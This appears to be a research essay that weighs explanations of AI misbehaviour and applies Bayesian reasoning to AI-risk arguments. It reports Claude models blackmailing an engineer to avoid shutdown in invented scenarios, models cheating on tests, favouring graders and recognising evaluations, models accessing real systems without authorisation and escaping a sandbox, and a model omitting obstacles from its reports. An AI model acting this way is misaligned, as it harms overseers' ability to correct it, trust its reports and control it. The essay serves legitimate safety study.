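- *Imitation of human traits:* models pick up lying, ambition and self-protection from human writing, including stories about dangerous machines. Barnett and colleagues' "human drives" theory is a version of this. Giving a model different stories, or a different character to play, should change what it does.
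- *Incoherent error:* models lose track of hard tasks and do harmful things that serve no goal. If the firm asked its program the same question a hundred times, the false answers should point in many directions instead of repeating one lie.
- *Fixable engineering faults:* somebody set a bad reward, built a test badly or left out some data. Misbehaviour should differ widely between models and mostly stop once somebody repairs the fault.

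These accounts overlap. Reward-seeking could be an alien drive, since few people want a high score from a grading script for its own sake, or it could be a means to another end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both kinds behave alike while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several similar motivations just as seriously.

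Narrow generalisation and imitation can both be true of a single incident, because the first explains why the safety training had no effect there and the second explains what the model did instead. "Fixable" describes how easily developers can remove a cause, so it could apply to any of the other five accounts.

The probabilities of these accounts therefore need not add up to 1, and ruling out one of them does not automatically help the rest.

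### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI compare this to a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. To tell the two kinds of model apart, they needed cases where the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

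The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training rather than describing such a conflict in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the description or might recognise a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. The researchers generated thousands of memos, news articles, meeting transcripts and other documents about an imaginary world, and trained the models on them. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

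Their early attempts described only one party's preferences, and this failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which European law required a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, and it adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and a second party opposite preferences. They trained two copies of each model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy, and calculated

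R(grader wants *f*, other party does not) − R(other party wants *f*, grader does not)

where R is how often the model does *f*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they built three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each.

They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the copies from later in the run sided more with the grader. Their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The most worrying test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest. This is how often it broke the promise:

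| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second column. The later copy broke it less often there, and often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. If the misbehaviour were incoherent error, there would be no reason to expect such a large difference in a consistent direction. A fixed urge to finish tasks does not explain the results either, because a model with that urge would not have kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader preferred honesty.

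This is the clearest result for any of the six accounts, but it has limits. The copies had no safety training, and the tests were mostly about programming. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that something in the documents favoured the grader for an unrelated reason. In the earlier copy, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But an oddity in the documents would not easily explain why the difference grew so much during training.

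The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the ordinary version, swapping the preferences shifted behaviour towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Learning to cheat seems to have made the model more attentive to graders in general.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. The result counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seekers, but one attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 result.

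### Why more varied training might make reward-seeking worse

How much reward-seeking a model learns may depend on how varied its training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

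Suppose a model trains on a hundred kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind earns rewards only there, while a reward-seeking habit of asking what the grader will check can earn them on all hundred. The habit might therefore come to dominate even if the model hardly ever showed it at first. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simplified mathematical model, describes the same trade-off, in which the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates.

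Varying the coin's position in training fixed the agent that ignored the moved coin, but Højmark and colleagues point out that the same approach may not work on a reward-seeker. Wherever developers put the coin, the reward-seeker will work out that the grader rewards collecting it and go to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that they expected training to produce goals nobody intended. But they also expect a tangle of crude impulses, not a single strategy that works almost everywhere. A reward-seeker is easier to study than such a tangle, because we know what it is trying to do and can change its beliefs to see how it responds. It could still be dangerous, because it might try to seize control of the process that scores it, and nobody knows what it would do without a grader.

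### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In scenarios that Anthropic invented, AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company looked for the cause in its Claude 4 models. They started with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
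2. Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
3. The safety training had gaps, and Claude filled them with what it had learned from human writing.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible for Claude's behaviour in the blackmail scenario. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the scenario Claude was acting on its own and could send emails. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Their explanation combines narrow generalisation from the safety training with imitation of fictional AIs.

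They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of these examples.

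A less direct approach used training examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Although these conversations look quite unlike the test, they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. If the blackmail came from a deep drive for self-preservation, it would be surprising for this training to remove more than two thirds of it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the training changed only the model's mask. The models also improved on broader tests, which makes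 this reply less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

Testing three specific hypotheses is a better way to argue by elimination than counting failures, but this investigation did not settle which hypothesis is right. A treatment that works does not always reveal the cause, just as glasses can correct poor eyesight whatever made it poor. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the first two hypotheses because models kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks meant to make the models harmless, chosen because they seemed most likely to help, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities does damage. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training encourages cheating.

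Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's behaviour improved faster in test scenarios when they added descriptions of tools to some of its safety training and made the instructions more varied. The model never needed the tools. This finding and the framework from Apollo Research could both be right, despite their apparent conflict over the effects of variety. Varied safety lessons may help a model apply those lessons more widely, while varied tasks with strict scoring teach it to pay attention to the scorer. Developers use both kinds of training, so they may be encouraging good values and reward-seeking in the same model.

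### Lessons that spread and lessons that don't

Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike those dilemmas.

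However, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, especially with poor data, can make it misbehave on general tasks. They call this emergent misalignment, according to a short survey of the field in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026). Højmark and colleagues cite similar findings about models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

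Narrow generalisation cannot explain this, because the model applied what it learned to situations that the training never covered. Imitation is a natural explanation, since a model that learns to do one bad thing may take on the character of someone who does such things, and human writing contains plenty of information about what else that person would do. Anthropic has a theory of why current training tends to produce human-like AIs. If it is right, we should expect a model that learns one vice to show others as well.

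We should then expect virtues to come in groups too, and some evidence suggests they do. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations, and its behaviour improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

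Some lessons from alignment training therefore generalise, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones will. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

### Faults that developers can repair

If misbehaviour comes from ordinary engineering faults, developers should be able to remove it one fault at a time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could do this. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix one kind of failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip.

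The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure that Chen and colleagues studied. The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had not used, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that alignment failures are generally hard to fix.

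The study by Chen and colleagues is weaker evidence about what causes the failures. It tested failures that researchers already knew how to measure, and they would not know how to measure a hidden drive. Anthropic also noted that such tests are only a rough guide to misalignment in the real world, and that the study did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The o3 results suggest that the improvements might disappear under such training.

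Differences between models also suggest that developers' choices matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8 percent. All these models learned from a great deal of human writing, so imitation alone does not explain why one cheated almost eighty times as often as another.

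A company's record can also change. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The two organisations used different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But if cheating were an unavoidable result of training, we would not expect such large differences. However, a model could also get a low score by recognising the scenarios as tests.

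Sometimes the fault lies in how a test was set up rather than in the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly been connected to the real internet. Setting up the test correctly would have prevented the damage, but it would not have shown whether Claude had enough clues to realise that the systems were real, or what it would have done if it had.

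### When a model suspects a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent misaligned on Anthropic's misalignment tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this result looked good until researchers discovered that the model had become much better at recognising tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

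Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment when a model can recognise tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-aligned model misbehaves 1 percent of the time in a certain situation, and a reward-seeker misbehaves 30 percent of the time if it thinks nobody is grading it. If the reward-seeker doesn't recognise the tests, one test without misbehaviour favours alignment by 0.99 to 0.70, and seven independent ones favour it by more than ten to one.

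Now suppose that the reward-seeker recognises 95 percent of tests and behaves like the aligned model in those. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in tests is

(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.0245

or about 2.5 percent. One clean result now favours alignment by only 0.99 to 0.9755, and reaching ten to one takes more than 150 clean results. Even that assumes the results are independent. If the model recognises every test of a certain design, repeating that design adds nothing.

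The 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Suspicion of a test also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. A model that takes a blackmail scenario for fiction may choose blackmail because the story seems to call for a villain.

Højmark and colleagues partly avoid the problem by changing a model's beliefs through training and measuring the difference between two copies instead of a single score. Researchers can also look inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that one such method found signs of attention to graders in about 5 percent of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

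### Comparing the accounts

The right account may not be among the six. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the current language for describing these models is probably holding the science back. He suggests describing smaller computations inside a model that particular situations trigger and that training strengthens or weakens. On this view, asking whether a model "is" a reward-seeker or has human vices might be like asking which of the four humours causes a fever, because the answer would require terms that are not on the list.

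The table compares how strongly each account led us to expect five of the findings. The ratings are the author's judgement, not results from the studies. "Little" means a finding barely helps or hurts an account.

| Account | Late o3 follows its grader | Ethical reasons and stories reduce blackmail | Narrow bad training spreads | Short extra training reduces known failures | Cheating varies widely between models |
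|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien drives | Little | Weakly against | Little | Weakly against | Little |
| Reward-seeking | Strongly for | Little | Little | Little | Weakly for |
| Narrow generalisation | Little | For | Against | Weakly for | Little |
| Imitation of human traits | Weakly against | For | For | Little | Weakly against |
| Incoherent error | Strongly against | Weakly against | Against | Little | Little |
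| Fixable engineering faults | Weakly against | For | Little | For | For |

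## Where the comparison with intelligent design holds and where it fails

The experiments on o3 and Claude tested specific explanations against each other. Someone who argues only from failed methods skips that testing and counts the failures as evidence for the theory they favour. Judges Overton and Jones rejected the same step when creationists took it. But the judges were ruling on a dispute about the history of life, and the dispute about AI risk concerns the future of a technology. Some of the objections to intelligent design therefore apply to AI unchanged, while others are much weaker.

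### The objections one at a time

The objection that *the options are not exhaustive* applies in full. "Current methods suffice" and "training gives AIs lethal alien drives" can both be false, just as evolution and the Arkansas version of creation could. Other options are even easier to find here. Critics of creationism could cite Wickramasinghe's comet theory, which few scientists accepted, while several other accounts of AI misbehaviour have experimental support. But the objection applies only to inferring a particular theory from the failure of alignment methods. Concluding from those failures that current methods are not good enough does not rely on a dichotomy.

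Critics of intelligent design also said that what is unexplained today may be explained tomorrow. Likewise, what does not work in AI alignment today may work tomorrow, but this is less comforting because alignment methods have to be found in time. An explanation of the flagellum would support evolution equally well whether it came in 2005 or 2060, but an alignment method discovered in 2060 would be useless to people who lost control of a superintelligence in 2040.

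The objection works against anyone who is sure that no method will arrive in time. Kraus quotes a post from April 2022 in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". The prediction that people won't try very hard is about human behavior, and a list of technical failures can't support it.

Whether *the burden of proof is unreasonable* depends on what the proof is for. Behe wanted every mutation in order, and some pessimists want a guarantee that a method will hold for a superintelligence. Nobody can give that guarantee today, but we expect something close to one from people who build airliners, and at least one AI company has accepted the principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run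 continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a thorough, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The company concedes that these arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A strict standard is therefore reasonable as a condition for building something dangerous, but using it to choose between theories is unfair unless the favoured theory has to meet it too. Nobody can show either that today's methods would work on a superintelligence or that a superintelligence would have alien drives.

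The objection that intelligent design relies on supernatural causes, which cannot be tested, does not apply to the theory of AI risk, because training is a physical process that researchers can repeat with one thing changed. They can't test a superintelligence, but only because none exists yet. Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism comes closest to this objection, since an AI that hid its aims perfectly would pass every test of its behaviour. Researchers could still look for the aims inside the model.

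Sober demands that a favoured explanation make predictions of its own. This demand applies to the alien-drives theory, which could meet it more easily than intelligent design could. We have no independent knowledge of what the designer of the flagellum wanted, but developers know what they rewarded a model for, so a supporter of the theory could say in advance which behaviour those rewards would not explain.

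Supporters have been slow to say what would prove them wrong. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, complains that people who think doom is inevitable have never done so, and lists two developments that should have changed their minds. Powerful AI turned out to need enormous amounts of computing, so it probably can't emerge in somebody's basement, and language models turned out to grasp human values fairly easily. The complaint is reasonable, but the point about values is weaker than it looks, because the alien-drives theory is about what an AI pursues, not what it understands. ChatGPT encouraged psychotic people's delusions even though it could explain why doing so is harmful.

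### A weaker theory to knock down

Evolution already had much independent support before anyone cited the flagellum against it, including fossils, the distribution of species and the genetic similarities between them. One unexplained structure could therefore weaken the case for it only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evolution starts with a probability of 99.9 percent, and that some puzzling feature is ten times as probable if evolution is false as if it is true. Observing that feature lowers the probability of evolution only to about 99 percent.

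Now suppose that the claim "current methods suffice" starts with a probability of 50 percent, and that a failed trial is ten times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This evidence is exactly as strong, but it lowers the claim's probability to about 9 percent.

Even 50 percent may be too high, because the claim has no comparable record of success and optimists do not always make it. Gyges quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks aligning agents like today's language models is "fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of achieving it within ten years. This forecast is optimistic, but it implies that the work isn't finished.

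Creationists greatly exaggerated the evidence against evolution and then counted it as evidence for design. People who argue from failed alignment methods need not exaggerate, because the claim that those methods have failed is well supported. Their reasoning goes wrong only if they then count the failures as evidence for one theory alone.

### Ten failures in ten tries

Failed methods also differ from failed explanations as evidence. The flagellum exists, so it has an explanation, no matter how many proposed explanations biologists have abandoned. A working alignment method might not exist, and each failure is direct evidence of how hard it is to find one. Similarly, if ten expeditions have failed to reach a summit, we can doubt that an eleventh will succeed without knowing why the others turned back.

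The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. Let *p* be the share of methods that work, and suppose we begin with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally probable. If the share is *p*, the probability that ten methods in a row fail is (1 − *p*)^10. Averaged over all the values of *p*, this comes to 1/11. The probability of ten failures followed by a success is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)^10, which is 1/132. So the probability that the next method works, given ten failures, is

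(1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12

or about 8 percent. Before any trials it was 1/2, and after a single failure it was 1/3. In general, after *s* successes in *n* tries, the next try succeeds with probability (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The calculation never mentions why the methods failed, so someone with no theory of AI risk at all can use it to justify pessimism about the next method.

Doubting that the next method will work is different from doubting that any future method will. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next ten works is 10/21, or about 48 percent. But this figure is too hopeful for anyone who suspects that the task is impossible, because the uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of zero. Suppose someone initially gives a 20 percent chance that no method can ever work and spreads the rest evenly as before. Ten failures should raise that 20 percent to about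 73. The next method then has only about a 2 percent chance of working, and the chance that at least one of the next ten works is about 13 percent.

All of these figures assume that nothing distinguishes the next method from the earlier ones. Laplace saw the limits of this assumption when he applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood *why* it rises should be much more confident than the rule suggests.

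The assumption fails if the methods share a flaw. Suppose all ten relied on reviewers who had ten seconds for each answer, and we initially think rushing is as likely to ruin every method as to make no difference. Ten failures were certain if rushing ruins every method, and had a probability of 1/11 if it makes no difference. The failures therefore raise the probability that rushing was to blame from 1/2 to 11/12.

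If the next method also uses rushed reviewers, it can work only if rushing makes no difference, so its chance is 1/12 × 1/12, or less than 1 percent. If the next method gives reviewers plenty of time, its chance is

(11/12 × 1/2) + (1/12 × 1/12)

or about 47 percent. In the first part of the sum, the ten failures had nothing to do with methods like this one, so it keeps the even chance of an untested method. The same ten failures can therefore justify near despair about one method and moderate hope about another. The calculation can ignore the cause only while we know nothing about it.

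A long run of failures does not show whether a shared flaw is to blame, because all ten methods would also have failed if no method could ever work. To find out, the firm has to try a method without the flaw.

The real record is also harder to count than this example because the count depends on what success means. Researchers, including Chen and colleagues, have often reduced known kinds of misbehaviour, but no one has yet tested a method for controlling a superintelligence on one. Failures on weaker systems are still evidence about that harder task, but it would be a mistake to enter each into Laplace's formula as a failed attempt at it.

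### A high risk without a theory

The alignment argument differs most from the creationist one when the true explanation is one that nobody has thought of. If evolution were false and an unknown natural process had built the flagellum, that would not support intelligent design. But if current alignment methods fall short for an unknown reason, the result could be just as deadly as the one the favoured theory predicts.

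The earlier probability example shows how much this matters. Suppose advanced AI would be safe if current methods suffice (A) and catastrophic if the favoured theory is true (T), and that half of the probability in the catch-all (C) belongs to explanations that lead to catastrophe. Then evidence rules out A and is neutral between everything else:

| | Probability before | Risk before | Probability after | Risk after |
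|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current methods suffice | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T: the favoured theory | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: the catch-all | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 |

The risk of catastrophe has doubled, from 35 to 70 percent, while T is still more likely false than true. Someone who holds these probabilities should be very worried about AI even though they should bet against T. Pointing out the false dichotomy refutes only the inference to T, so critics are wrong to use it to dismiss the danger.

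The 70 percent depends on the guess that half of C is catastrophic, and that guess is as hard to defend as any other number for the catch-all. If *q* is the catastrophic share of C, the risk after A fails is

0.4 + 0.6*q*

If everything in C were harmless, the risk would be 40 percent, which is the probability of T. The risk exceeds 50 percent when *q* is above one sixth. C includes ordinary engineering faults, which developers might notice and repair before anything terrible happened, so *q* could be low. But C also includes AIs that serve competing companies too faithfully, so a *q* of zero would be hard to justify.

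The example also assumes that people build advanced AI and rely on the methods that failed. If they stopped, or found a better method first, the risk would be lower.

### The same mistake in reverse

Optimists can commit the same fallacy by showing that one theory of catastrophe is false, or at least badly supported, and concluding that AI is safe. AI could be dangerous even if the alien-drives theory is false, just as evolution and intelligent design could both be false.

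If an experiment rules out T instead of A and is neutral between the other two, the same starting probabilities give A a probability of 0.625 and C 0.375. Catastrophe has a 50 percent chance under C, so the risk falls from 35 to about 19 percent. The optimist can rightly call this real progress, but few people would board an aeroplane with a 19 percent chance of crashing. If A has already failed, refuting T leaves only C, and the risk falls from 70 to 50 percent, which is a smaller proportional reduction.

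Gyges makes a good argument of the limited kind. Before 2022, many discussions of AI risk concerned "FOOM", the idea that an AI in a basement might improve itself so quickly that it would overpower human society. Today's systems need vast amounts of electricity and equipment, and Gyges estimates that perhaps five companies do frontier research. Gyges rightly concludes only that anyone who feared AI partly because of the basement scenario should now be less afraid. How much less depends on how much of the person's fear came from that scenario. An AI that went wrong in one of those companies' data centres could still be dangerous.

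Gyges criticizes the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is to ban it for a long time or forever. Gyges rejects the premise and infers, again too quickly, that the conclusion is also wrong. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might still want a ban. Gyges also argues that campaigning for a ban could get in the way of more useful measures, such as safety evaluations and rules about when to release a model, but that argument has to be judged separately from the refutation of inevitable doom.

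Gyges sees AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. This is a positive claim, so it needs positive evidence, just as the claim that there was a designer does. An engineer who shows that a bridge will not collapse in high winds has not shown that it can carry lorries. For AI, that evidence would look something like the safety cases that OpenAI hopes for, which would have to address the other ways a system could cause harm as well as the one a critic has refuted. Kraus, who finds Yudkowsky and Soares's case unproven, also thinks it "far too early for skeptics to declare victory", since the same uncertainty applies to the skeptics' position.

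### Deciding without knowing the cause

People often have to act before anyone knows why a system misbehaves. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex tasks without human help, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

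Jain did not say what caused this behaviour, and OpenAI did not need to know the cause to decide to hold the model back. It needed a standard, evidence that the model fell short of it, and some reason to think that the model would behave similarly with real users. Holding the model back made sense whether it had learned to please its grader, its safety training had gaps, or somebody had set a bad reward. If the tests were misleading and the model was fine, the company lost some time and money.

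OpenAI had taken a bigger step a month earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. The escape was reason enough to pause, but the company needs at least a guess about what went wrong to decide which safety work should get those resources.

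A wrong guess about why an alignment method failed could make the problem worse. More varied training is a natural remedy if the safety lessons were too narrow, but with strict scoring it might strengthen a habit of seeking reward. Developers who know only that their method failed can't tell which effect the training would have.

Some precautions are useful under many theories. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously check the memories, outputs and emails of more powerful systems for signs of malice. This might catch an AI that had strange goals or had picked up human vices. It would do much less about an AI that was carrying out a malicious owner's instructions, especially if the owner also controlled the monitor. Supporters of a broader precaution need to agree less about the cause of the danger, but they still have to agree on which dangers it should cover.

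How long to stop training also depends on what causes the failures. If they come from engineering faults, a company might resume after a few months of repairs. If current techniques tend to produce lethal goals that testing cannot reveal, a few months would achieve almost nothing, and something like Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would make more sense. The failures alone could justify a short government pause, but a ban lasting decades would require good reason to think the danger will last that long.

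OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report on it. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release, so withholding GPT-6.1 may have protected users without removing the cause of the fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its better results less reassuring.
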